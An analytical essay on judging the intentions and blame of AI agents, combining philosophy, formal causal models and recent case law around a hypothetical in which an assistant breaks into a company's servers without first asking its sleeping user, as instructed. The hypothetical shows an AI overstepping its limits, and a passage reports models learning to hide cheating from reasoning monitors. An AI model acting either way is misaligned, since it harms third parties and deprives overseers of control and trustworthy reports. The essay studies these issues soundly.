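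But a chain of thought can leave out what mattered most. In another study, researchers put hints about the right answer into multiple-choice questions. The hints often changed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning mentioned this influence in only 20–30% of cases. Some researchers have interpreted such omissions as attempts to deceive. A simpler possibility is that the text is incomplete, as people's explanations are when something influences them without their noticing. Training can also make the text less informative. Summerfield and colleagues report that when developers monitored models' reasoning to prevent cheating, the models stopped revealing their cheating in it, which suggests that they had learned to leave it out.

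In 2025, Smith and colleagues considered chains of thought a sound basis for labelling deception in the models of the time, but doubted that this would last. By April 2026, Shaffer Shane and colleagues saw an advantage in monitoring what agents do, because this would still work if the agents' written reasoning stopped being reliable.

Alice's assistant wrote that it would have consulted her if she had been awake. Y could test this by rerunning the task many times with messages showing that Alice was awake. If the assistant broke in without asking just as often, her being asleep wasn't why it failed to consult her. Y could also delete the assistant's sentence, let the model continue from there, and see whether it broke in less often.

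### Which account fits

Bratman's account fits current coding agents best, because it defines an intention by the role it plays, and an agent's plans play much of that role within a single session. Davidson's account fits less securely. Researchers have found internal states that represent a situation and affect what a model does, but it is much less clear that anything in a model is a desire rather than text describing one. Anscombe's account fits worst, because although a coding agent can correct its work to match its plan, nobody has shown that it knows what it is doing without having to read its own record.

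It is therefore reasonable to say that Alice's assistant intended to break into Z's servers, if this means the break-in was part of a plan it would have kept pursuing by other means. Saying that it *knowingly* ignored her instruction is a stronger claim, and the sentence in its log isn't enough to support it.

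## Can intention and blame be calculated?

Programmers wrote down the intentions of the earlier programs that adopted Bratman's idea, so nobody has to work them out. Researchers call these programs BDI agents, after the beliefs, desires and intentions they list. In 1990 Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque published a logic in which an agent intends an outcome, roughly, if it has a plan that it justifiably believes will achieve that outcome. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff treated an intention as a set of states of the world that the agent has committed to reaching.

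*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) points out that if a BDI agent does harm, an investigator can find its intentions in its code. A language model's weights contain no explicit list of intentions, so several researchers have tried to calculate intention and blame from what a system would have done in different circumstances.

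### Causal models

Most of these calculations use a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, illustrate this with a runaway trolley. It will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever, which sends it down a side track where it will kill one. Let A be 1 if the person pulls the lever and 0 if not. Let F be 1 if the five die, and S be 1 if the person on the side track dies. The equations are:

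F = 1 − A

S = A

To work out what would have happened otherwise, we replace one equation with a fixed value and recalculate the rest. This replacement is called an intervention. For example, replacing S = A with S = 0 gives a world in which pulling the lever kills nobody. Correlations are enough for prediction, as Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) note in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, but working out the effect of an intervention takes more. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Someone who is unsure which equations or starting conditions are correct can consider several possibilities and give each a probability.

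A simple model of Alice's case has one variable for the assistant's action, which is either to break in or to wait. That choice affects whether the assistant gets the document, which in turn affects whether Alice gets into the class. The break-in also affects how long Z's outage lasts and whether strangers' documents leak.

### Blame as a number

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame for an outcome by comparing the act with an alternative. First they find how much more likely the act made the outcome:

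δ = max(0, probability of the outcome given the act − probability given the alternative)

They then reduce this figure if the alternative would have cost more:

blame = δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

The extra cost counts as zero if the alternative had a lower cost. N must be larger than the cost of any available act, and a larger N makes cost less of an excuse. The degree of blame is the highest result across all the alternatives. The calculation includes cost because we don't usually blame Bob for Tom's death if Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life.

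The numbers below are invented, and they count missing the class as a cost of waiting.

| | Break in | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a leak | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Cost of effort | 1 | 0 |
| Cost of missing the class | 0 | 3 |
| Total cost | 1 | 3 |

Breaking in raises the chance of a leak by 0.5, and waiting costs 2 more. If N is 10, the assistant's blame for the leak is 0.5 × (10 − 2)/10 = 0.4. If N were 100, the extra cost would hardly reduce the blame, which would be 0.49.

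This figure covers only the leak. Z's maintenance would have kept the service down for a while whatever the assistant did, so the assistant's blame for that part of the outage is zero. The figure depends on what was likely beforehand, so it would still be 0.4 if by luck nothing had leaked. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a definition of causation to answer the separate question of whether the break-in actually caused a leak.

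Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also use "blame" in a weaker sense than most people do. In the trolley problem, someone who pulls the lever to save five people gets the maximum blame for the one death. They acknowledge that others might prefer to call this responsibility.

### What the act was for

The definitions of intention need a utility, a number for how much the agent wants each result. On this account, an agent intends an *act* if it has at least one alternative and the act's expected utility is at least as high as any alternative's. With the invented numbers, breaking in has a higher expected utility than waiting, so the assistant intended to break in.

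In Davidson's example, a climber's grip loosened because the thought of letting go unnerved him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that he didn't intend to let go, because by then he had no alternative. That answer is right, but someone had to decide that the climber had no options before the formula could give it.

To test whether the agent intended a particular *outcome*, we hold that outcome at the value the act would give it, whichever act the agent chooses, and ask whether some other act would then be at least as good. If so, the outcome was part of the reason for the act. Suppose the assistant gives no weight to the outage or the leak.

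| What is guaranteed | Cost of breaking in | Cost of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 3 | Breaking in is better |
| Access to the document | 1 | 0 | Waiting is better, so access was intended |
| A longer outage | 1 | 3 | Breaking in is still better, so the outage was a side effect |
| A leak | 1 | 3 | Breaking in is still better, so the leak was a side effect |

The full definition is more complicated because people can have several reasons for one act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch because he wants both of them dead. If either were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so the simple test would imply that he intended neither death. Under the full definition, an agent intends every outcome in the smallest set of outcomes that would make another act at least as good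 if they were all guaranteed.

An agent can intend to affect a variable without wanting the value it ends up with. Suppose a surgeon performs a dangerous operation to save a patient, who dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but didn't intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore also require the intended outcome to be the best of those the agent considered possible.

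### Inferring intention from behaviour

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that this last condition gives the wrong answer when chance is involved. Their example is an algorithm that recommends videos and gets a reward when the user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm its best result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to "watch" only when he falls asleep, although it can't influence whether he does.

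Ward and colleagues fix this by considering outcomes in particular circumstances. On their definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome with one act if another act would be just as good, were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. The guarantee applies only in the circumstances where the agent's reason for acting was to bring the outcome about. The algorithm therefore intends the watching that its recommendations cause, but not the watching that happens by accident. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision was a cause of that outcome according to its own model of the world.

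The definition covers means as well as ends. If fetching coffee requires a robot to buy beans, work an espresso machine and prevent people from switching it off, the robot intends all of these steps, because it would skip any step that was going to happen anyway.

Nobody can look up the utilities of most trained systems, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test. The tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its policy. They prove that the test agrees with the original definition if the system always chooses the best policy, whatever the tester changes, and switches from its original policy when an alternative is equally good.

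They first apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character collects a coin. One program had trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the character, the program still sent it to the end of the level, so on this test it had not intended to get the coin. Another program, trained with coins in different places, no longer went to the end, so by the same test it had intended to get the coin. Strictly, the test should also cover every combination of outcomes that includes the coin, but Ward and colleagues say this is infeasible.

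Ward and colleagues then tried the test on OpenAI's GPT-4. When a user who seemed to be having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not treat themselves. When the message added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help. In another conversation, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, and stopped if the user had already said "banana" but continued if the user had said "apple".

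A third case shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have known already, but given more weight to avoiding harm because of the new wording.

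The added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and named the explosive. A prompt that named the explosive without claiming any knowledge of it would help to separate the effects of these two changes. The banana test is more convincing because "apple" served as this kind of control. These demonstrations used only a few conversations, so they do not measure how often GPT-4 behaves in these ways.

Ward and colleagues also assume that a language model has changed its policy whenever its answers differ in meaning. This makes the test easy to pass. On the same assumption, a thermostat would intend to warm the room, because it stops heating when the room is going to be warm anyway. They reply that the test is more appropriate the better a system can be modelled as a rational agent. They think GPT-4 comes close enough for the test to be useful, though they admit it is unclear how far their assumptions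 hold for language models.

### How close to the most harmful policy?

Cano Córdoba and colleagues start from a harmful event and ask how nearly the system did everything it could to bring it about. They compare its policy with the policies that would have made the event most likely and least likely:

intention quotient = (actual probability − lowest probability) / (highest probability − lowest probability)

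The denominator of this fraction is the *scope of agency*, or how much the system could have changed the chance of the outcome. Suppose a driving program could have made the chance of a collision anything from 0.2 to 0.8, and its driving made it 0.7. Its intention quotient would be 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and its scope of agency would be 0.6. A high quotient means little if the scope is small.

They tested this in a simulation of a car hitting a pedestrian on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocked the view. If the scope was at least 0.5, they counted a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it. For the original accident, the quotient was 0.73 and the scope was only 0.18, because there was little the car could have done. They then varied the road surface, the pedestrian's caution and whether the truck was there, for three driving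 programs.

| Driving program | Scenarios analysed | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Second | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Third | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

A serious weakness of the quotient is that it can be high for a side effect, as it is with the invented numbers for Alice's case. If the assistant could only break in or wait, the highest chance of a leak was 0.6 and the lowest was 0.1. It broke in, so its quotient for the leak is (0.6 − 0.1)/(0.6 − 0.1) = 1, and its scope of agency is 0.5. By the thresholds of the driving study, these values are evidence that the assistant intended the leak, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition classes as a side effect. The procedure would stop there, because it examines other scenarios only when the first result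 is inconclusive. A car that speeds because its passenger is late could get a high quotient for collisions in the same way.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues say their method gives only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because it doesn't reveal what the system believed. They plan to consider several possible intentions at once, which could help. For now, a high quotient is better evidence that a system failed to avoid harm than that it aimed to cause it.

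### Whose probabilities and costs?

Blame can depend heavily on whose probabilities we use. If the assistant had estimated the chance of a leak after a break-in at 0.15, its blame would be 0.05 × 0.8, or only 0.04. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that we needn't use the agent's own beliefs. A drunk driver may think he is safe, and a doctor may not know about a drug's dangers because he was too lazy to read the warnings. In such cases, we can use the probabilities the person should have had.

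The same problem arises with costs. Suppose the assistant treated missing the class as a cost of 9 instead of 3. Waiting would then cost 8 more than breaking in, and the assistant's blame would fall to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A system would be less to blame for a leak the more weight it gave to bookings, which is absurd. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) allows society to set the costs, which avoids this result. But people will disagree about what a reasonable person would believe or value, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit.

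This reply works better for blame than for intention. If we replace the assistant's utilities with a reasonable person's, we learn what a reasonable person would have intended, not what the assistant intended. Some systems may also have no probabilities. A "model-free" program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards, without predicting their results. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that such a program may still count as intending what it was rewarded for, but concedes that this may use the word "belief" too loosely.

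Another option is to look at the designers. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) does this with Ward and colleagues' definition, counting an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for an algorithm's structure. Investigators can at least question designers and read their documents. But this seems to establish what the designers intended, and nobody at Y designed the assistant to break into Z.

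### Which alternatives count?

Suppose the assistant could also have phoned Alice, who had a copy of the document on her laptop. Waking her would have had a cost of 2 and left the chance of a leak at 0.1. That cost is 1 more than the cost of breaking in, so the blame relative to phoning is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The assistant's overall blame is the highest result across the alternatives, so adding this option raises it from 0.4 to 0.45.

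What the assistant intended also depends on which alternatives we compare with breaking in. If the only alternative is phoning Alice, the assistant broke in to let her sleep, not to get the document, since a call would have produced it too. If the alternatives are waiting and phoning, the assistant intended both to get the document and to avoid waking her.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that what a person intends depends on which alternative the act is compared with. They describe someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both results. If the alternative is another job at the same pay, which would have pleased his parents, he intends only to impress his girlfriend. They suggest comparing an act with doing nothing, with what others expected, or with what society regards as the moral choice. In Alice's case, there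 is good reason to include the phone call in the comparison, because she had told the assistant to ask her first.

### How finely should we describe the outcome?

In another version of the trolley case, the side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley stops only because it hits the person on the side track. Whoever pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him if the model has separate variables for the collision and his death, and intends both if one variable covers them.

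The same choice could decide whether Alice's assistant intended to expose strangers' files. Suppose it could get the document only by removing the protection from everything Z stored. The exposure counts as intended in a model with one variable for "the files are unprotected", but as a side effect in a model with separate variables for Alice's document and the other files.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that intention depends on the model, and that the coarser model is appropriate for someone who can't imagine hitting the person without killing him. So the variables should follow the distinctions the agent itself makes. This rule is sensible, but applying it to a language model requires finding out which distinctions the system makes. Another approach makes the choice of variables matter less. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds definitions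 of what criminal law calls oblique intent, which covers some side effects. These definitions don't require knowledge of the agent's utilities.

### When several agents contribute

The blame formula can fail badly for groups. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where all the fish will die if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so he does too. Because his own choice makes almost no difference, the formula assigns him close to zero blame. Yet the fishermen as a group are clearly to blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had noticed the problem and suggested treating the fishermen as a single agent.

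Friedenberg and Halpern judge a group's blame by how hard it would have been for its members to coordinate. Fishermen who overfish have little blame as a group if no two of them shared a language, but a lot if they could easily have agreed on a fine for overfishing. Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's blame using the *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory that gives each member the average of what they add to every possible subgroup.

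Suppose the developer of Alice's assistant could have cut the chance of a leak by 0.1 alone, Y could have cut it by 0.3 alone, and the two together could have cut it by 0.5. These numbers are again invented, and the example ignores costs. The developer adds 0.1 if we count it first and 0.2 if we count it after Y, so its share is the average, 0.15. Y adds 0.3 if counted first and 0.4 if counted second, so its share is 0.35. The two shares add up to the group's 0.5.

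The Shapley value is the only rule that divides all the blame among the people involved, doesn't depend on how they are labelled, and never lowers a person's blame when they add more to the blame of every subgroup. Friedenberg and Halpern note that the philosopher David Cooper would probably reject the requirement to divide all the blame. Cooper compared some collective wrongs to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination, so that no ingredient has its own share. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) reports a different objection, that whoever contributes most to a joint task may end up with the most blame. Friedenberg and Halpern allow each agent only one action, whereas an AI agent may take hundreds, each depending on what other agents have just done.

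*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) discusses two assassins who shoot a victim through the heart at the same moment. Neither could have prevented the death, but both are clearly responsible for it. If each was sure the other would shoot, the original formula gives both zero blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this kind of result. In their example, Jones votes for a candidate whom the army will install even if the candidate loses. They think it is reasonable to give Jones no blame if the army is certain to succeed, but add that nobody could be certain of this.

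Beckers instead requires agents to minimise the chance of the outcome and, where possible, the chance that they themselves *cause* it. Each assassin could have avoided causing the death by not firing, however sure he was that the victim would die. This seems a better rule for AI agents that work alongside one another. Without it, two agents that deleted the same database at the same moment could each have zero blame, because each had good evidence that the other was about to delete it.

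## Who has acted, and with what intent, in the eyes of the law?

Z can't sue Alice's assistant, and no prosecutor can charge it, because only legal persons, such as people and companies, can be defendants. Z's lawyers therefore have to show that, in law, a person or company committed the break-in. For many crimes and some contract disputes, lawyers also have to show what that person intended or knew.

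### Acting through someone else

Agency law already has rules for when one person's act binds another. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the American rules, describes agency as a relationship in which the principal agrees that the agent will act for her and under her control, and the agent agrees to do so. If Alice hires Ben to book her classes, for example, Alice is the principal and Ben is her agent.

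Ben has *actual authority* to take a step if he reasonably believes, from what Alice has said or done, that she wants him to take it. If she tells him to book a class, he can pay the usual fee unless she has told him to ask before buying anything.

*Apparent authority* depends on what the other side reasonably believes because of something the principal did. If Alice tells the studio that Ben handles her bookings, and then privately tells him to spend no more than £50, the studio can still hold her to a £60 booking.

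*Ratification* is approval after the act. If Ben books a class without authority and Alice accepts the booking, knowing the relevant facts, it binds her as if she had authorised it from the start.

Apparent authority is the easiest of these rules to adapt to software, because it depends on Alice's conduct and the studio's belief. A studio that receives a booking from her account, paid for with her card, has good reason to think she wants it. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and philosophers disagree about whether software believes anything. Software also cannot agree to a legal relationship. The *Restatement*'s commentary says that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions in ways nobody anticipated.

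Roman law dealt with a similar problem. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, point out that slaves were not legal persons, but their masters could be liable for deals the slaves made. A master was fully liable if he had ordered the deal. If the slave was managing a fund that the master had set aside, called a *peculium*, the master was liable only up to its value. Alice's card, with its payment limit, is rather like such a fund.

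None of this helps Z much, since Z made no deal with the assistant and didn't rely on any appearance of authority. American employers are also liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, but not for an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Applying that rule to software would again require deciding what the software intended. IMDA's working group briefly considered agency rules but chose to focus on contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs).

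### Who entered Amazon's computers?

An American appeals court recently had to decide who acts when an AI agent visits a website. The AI company Perplexity offers a browser called Comet, whose optional Assistant can shop for the user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026 (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company kept using Facebook members' accounts, with the members' permission, after Facebook told it to stop.

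On 4 August 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, and the judges held that this word covers people and organisations but not software. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes them describing the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

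Their choice depended on how messages travel between the computers:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find a product.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The browser on the user's own computer communicates with Amazon.

Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* stresses that Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser feature that fills in a user's address. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers were directing where the Assistant went, so the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's.

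Amazon's point is good, but it doesn't quite show that Perplexity *accessed* anything. Someone who directs a burglar by phone hasn't entered the house, though he may well share responsibility for the burglary. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested another comparison, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in. He remarked that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy", according to a report carried by Stockopedia.

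If Perplexity ran the same browser on its own servers, its machines would be communicating with Amazon's, and the answer might change. In its story, IMDA doesn't say where Alice's assistant runs. A court following this reasoning might say that Alice entered Z's servers while she was asleep if the assistant runs on her laptop, but that Y entered them if it runs in Y's data centre. This would be an odd way to decide who is responsible, since where the browser runs doesn't affect what Alice or Y knew or wanted.

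Comet's users wanted to visit Amazon, so it was natural to treat the visit as theirs. Alice, by contrast, wanted her document but hadn't asked anyone to break into Z's servers.

The judges limited their ruling to "access" under the CFAA on the facts before them and didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Amazon Injunction*, they also acknowledged that more autonomous designs could present different facts. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's article, thinks the ruling invites courts to look closely at how much a provider does to help its users. At some undefined point, the provider could become the one who acts.

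The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. But attributing the access to users does little to remove that worry, and Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against them.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider the August ruling, but a further decision on 10 September left it in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon then amended its complaint to rely more on contract law and to accuse Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. At about the same time, Amazon blocked Muse, a personal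 agent from Meta, for violating its conditions of use. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) points out that those conditions are an agreement with the shopper, not with Meta, although all of Amazon's stated complaints were about Meta.

In November, the district judge in Amazon's case against Perplexity indicated that a claim about what Perplexity's own employees had done might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but allowed claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). If messages travel differently on those devices, Perplexity could be the one accessing Amazon when a customer shops by phone, even if it isn't when she uses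 her laptop.

### A chatbot and a hiring system

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for inaccurate information from the chatbot on its website. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot told him that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. Another page on the site said that he couldn't claim it after travelling. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument remarkable. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot's information accurate.

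The tribunal didn't need to decide whether the chatbot had authority to make promises, because a false statement on a company's website misleads customers whether an employee typed it or a program generated it. Alice's case is harder because Y never presented the break-in to anyone as its own act.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the "agent" is the company that supplies the software. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. American employment law covers employers' agents as well as employers, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed him to argue that Workday was such an agent. She reasoned that the employers had allegedly handed over to Workday a job that people traditionally do, deciding which applicants to reject and which to consider further. She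 saw no reason to treat software that makes such decisions differently from a person who makes them.

This ruling decided only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could support a claim of *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage. Such a claim doesn't require proof that anyone meant to discriminate.

In these cases, whether the user or the company acted depends on the legal wrong in question, such as accessing a computer, misleading a customer or screening out job applicants. Y could therefore escape liability for accessing Z's servers and still be liable for supplying an unsafe product.

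### What the programmer knew

The Singapore case *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020) shows how courts can look for a state of mind behind an automatic transaction. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using a program. Quoine failed to update some security credentials, which cut its software off from outside market prices. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, another cryptocurrency, in case market data ran short. The program sold ether at this price, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

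Quoine relied on the doctrine of *unilateral mistake*, which lets a court set aside a contract if one side made a mistake and the other knew about it when they made the contract. Two programs had made these contracts overnight, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program. He didn't know that the other traders would be acting by mistake, so the contracts stood. This makes sense for a *deterministic* program, which always gives the same output for the same input. The programmer had chosen the number 10 himself, and the program did what he had told it to do.

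The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, said the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He believed any such trader would have recognised a serious error, and that the trades should therefore be reversed.

The majority's test is much harder to apply to an AI agent. Suppose Alice allows her assistant to buy concert tickets without asking, and a theatre accidentally lists £200 tickets at £2. The assistant buys four. The developer trained the model without thinking about this concert, Y wrote general instructions for shopping, and Alice asked for good seats. None of them entered the £2 price or decided what the assistant should do about suspicious prices. If the test requires one of them to have known of the mistake in advance, the theatre will almost always lose.

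IMDA points out more generally that an agent may make choices its programmer or user never considered, which could let whoever controls the agent disclaim responsibility on the grounds that its behavior was unexpected. A company might then be better off knowing less about how its agent behaves.

Under Mance's test, the theatre has a good case, because a reasonable buyer would realise that £2 was a mistake. The test doesn't require any view about what goes on inside the model. But if the tickets had been listed at £120, they might have been a genuine bargain, and neither side could be sure what a court would decide. IMDA mentions this loss of commercial certainty as a drawback, though it seems worth accepting for obvious errors. However, a reasonable trader's view of a price doesn't show whether anyone intended a break-in.

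### Purpose, knowledge and recklessness

Criminal lawyers call the state of mind that a crime requires *mens rea*. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1962), which many American states have drawn on, distinguishes four levels of fault. The table applies them to an engineer at Y who releases Alice's assistant. (Combining what different employees knew into a company's state of mind is a separate problem.)

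| Level of fault | What it requires | The engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It is the person's conscious object to bring about the result | She wants the assistant to break into servers |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | She doesn't want break-ins, but knows that the assistant will break in whenever a page fails to load |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave | Tests show that the assistant sometimes breaks in, and she releases it without a safeguard |
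| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but isn't | She doesn't test the assistant, and any competent engineer would have |

English courts use the term *oblique intent* for some results that a person foresees but doesn't want. A standard example is a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on its cargo. He may hope the crew survive, but he knows they almost certainly won't. In *R v Woollin* (1998), the House of Lords held that a jury may find intent if the result was virtually certain and the defendant realised this.

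Under the formal definitions of intention, whether someone intended a result could depend on how finely a modeller divided up the outcome. That choice matters less under the *Woollin* test. If a person removed the protection from all of Z's files to get one document, and knew that this was virtually certain to expose the others, a jury could find that he intended the exposure. A 0.6 chance of a leak, as in the earlier invented figures, would be too uncertain for oblique intent, but someone who knew of the risk might be reckless.

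Alice herself reaches none of the higher levels. She didn't want a break-in or know that there would be one. Y had warned her that the assistant might take unexpected actions, but such a general warning isn't enough to show that she consciously disregarded a substantial risk of burglary.

### A break-in that no person chose

Computer-crime statutes are mostly written for cases in which someone chose to enter the computer. The CFAA originally applied to people who accessed computers "knowingly". In 1986, Congress changed this to "intentionally" in the relevant provisions, partly to avoid punishing people who stumbled into someone else's files. An engineer who recklessly releases a dangerous assistant may deserve punishment, but it is hard to say that she intentionally accessed Z.

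Alice intended to access her document on Z's servers through a link she was entitled to use. A prosecutor might argue that she therefore intended to access the servers. But the basic offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires more than intent to access. A person must cause a computer to do something with intent to secure access to a program or data, and must also know that the intended access is unauthorised, which Alice did not.

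The elements of the crime are therefore split between Alice and the assistant. The assistant performed the steps of the break-in. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Alice may have been the one who accessed Z, but she didn't choose the intrusion. Even if the assistant formed a plan to break in, as Bratman's account suggests, nobody can charge it because it isn't a person. At the Perplexity hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The judges could decide the case without answering his question because they held that "whoever" means a person.

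The problem does not arise if Alice wanted the break-in. Someone who sends an unwitting child to steal is guilty of theft through an *innocent agent*. Likewise, a person who deliberately uses software to break into a server has the purpose that the crime requires, so a court need not find one in the software. An American court can also treat someone as knowing a fact if he believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A man who suspects that his AI agent steals passwords and turns off its logs to avoid finding out may therefore be as guilty as if he had read them.

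### Judging people without finding a guilty mind

In "The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions" (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from the view that AI programs have no intentions. They argue that the law should judge the people and companies behind these programs by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care to reduce risk. They also argue that nobody should owe less care because they replaced a human agent with software.

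In Alice's case, a court using this approach would ask what a reasonable provider would have done before releasing an assistant with access to a whole computer. Y relied on the model to follow an instruction to ask first, and had no barrier to make it wait. The court could find this careless without interpreting the sentence about Alice being asleep. That finding would not settle how negligence or strict liability would divide the cost.

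Ayres and Balkin also describe how the law can deal with missing intentions by presuming that an actor intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions. This presumption would make the assistant's prolonging of Z's outage intentional, and perhaps the leak too. That would help Z if its claim required intent, but a court would still need a reason to treat the assistant's presumed intention as Alice's or Y's.

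Mukherjee and Chang propose a framework they call *operational agency*, which uses observable features of an AI system as evidence about the people responsible for it. The way the system pursues goals stands in for intent, the way it predicts results for foresight, and its safety architecture for the standard of care. They would combine this evidence in a graph of how people, companies and programs influenced one another. They describe the framework as a legal fiction for tracing human fault, and they don't want to make AI a legal person.

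| Feature | Evidence in Alice's case | What it might show about people |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | The assistant switched to breaking in when the page failed to load | The assistant treated the break-in as a means, though this doesn't show that anyone at Y wanted it |
| Predictive processing | It wrote that the action was high-impact | Testing might have revealed that it takes such actions |
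| Safety architecture | An instruction told it to ask first, but nothing forced it to wait | Y may have relied on too weak a safeguard |

The second and third rows are more useful than the first. Even if the text about a high-impact action doesn't reveal what caused the break-in, investigators can ask whether Y ran trials that would have exposed such behaviour, and what it did about the results. People at Y also chose the safety architecture. The first row is good evidence about the assistant's behaviour, but there is a large gap between what the assistant was pursuing and what any person intended.

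If courts ignored this gap, they could convict people who meant no harm. Suppose a court treated the assistant's pursuit of the document as an intention to break in, and attributed that intention to Alice because the assistant was working for her. She would be guilty of deliberately breaking into Z, even though she was asleep and had told the assistant to ask her first.

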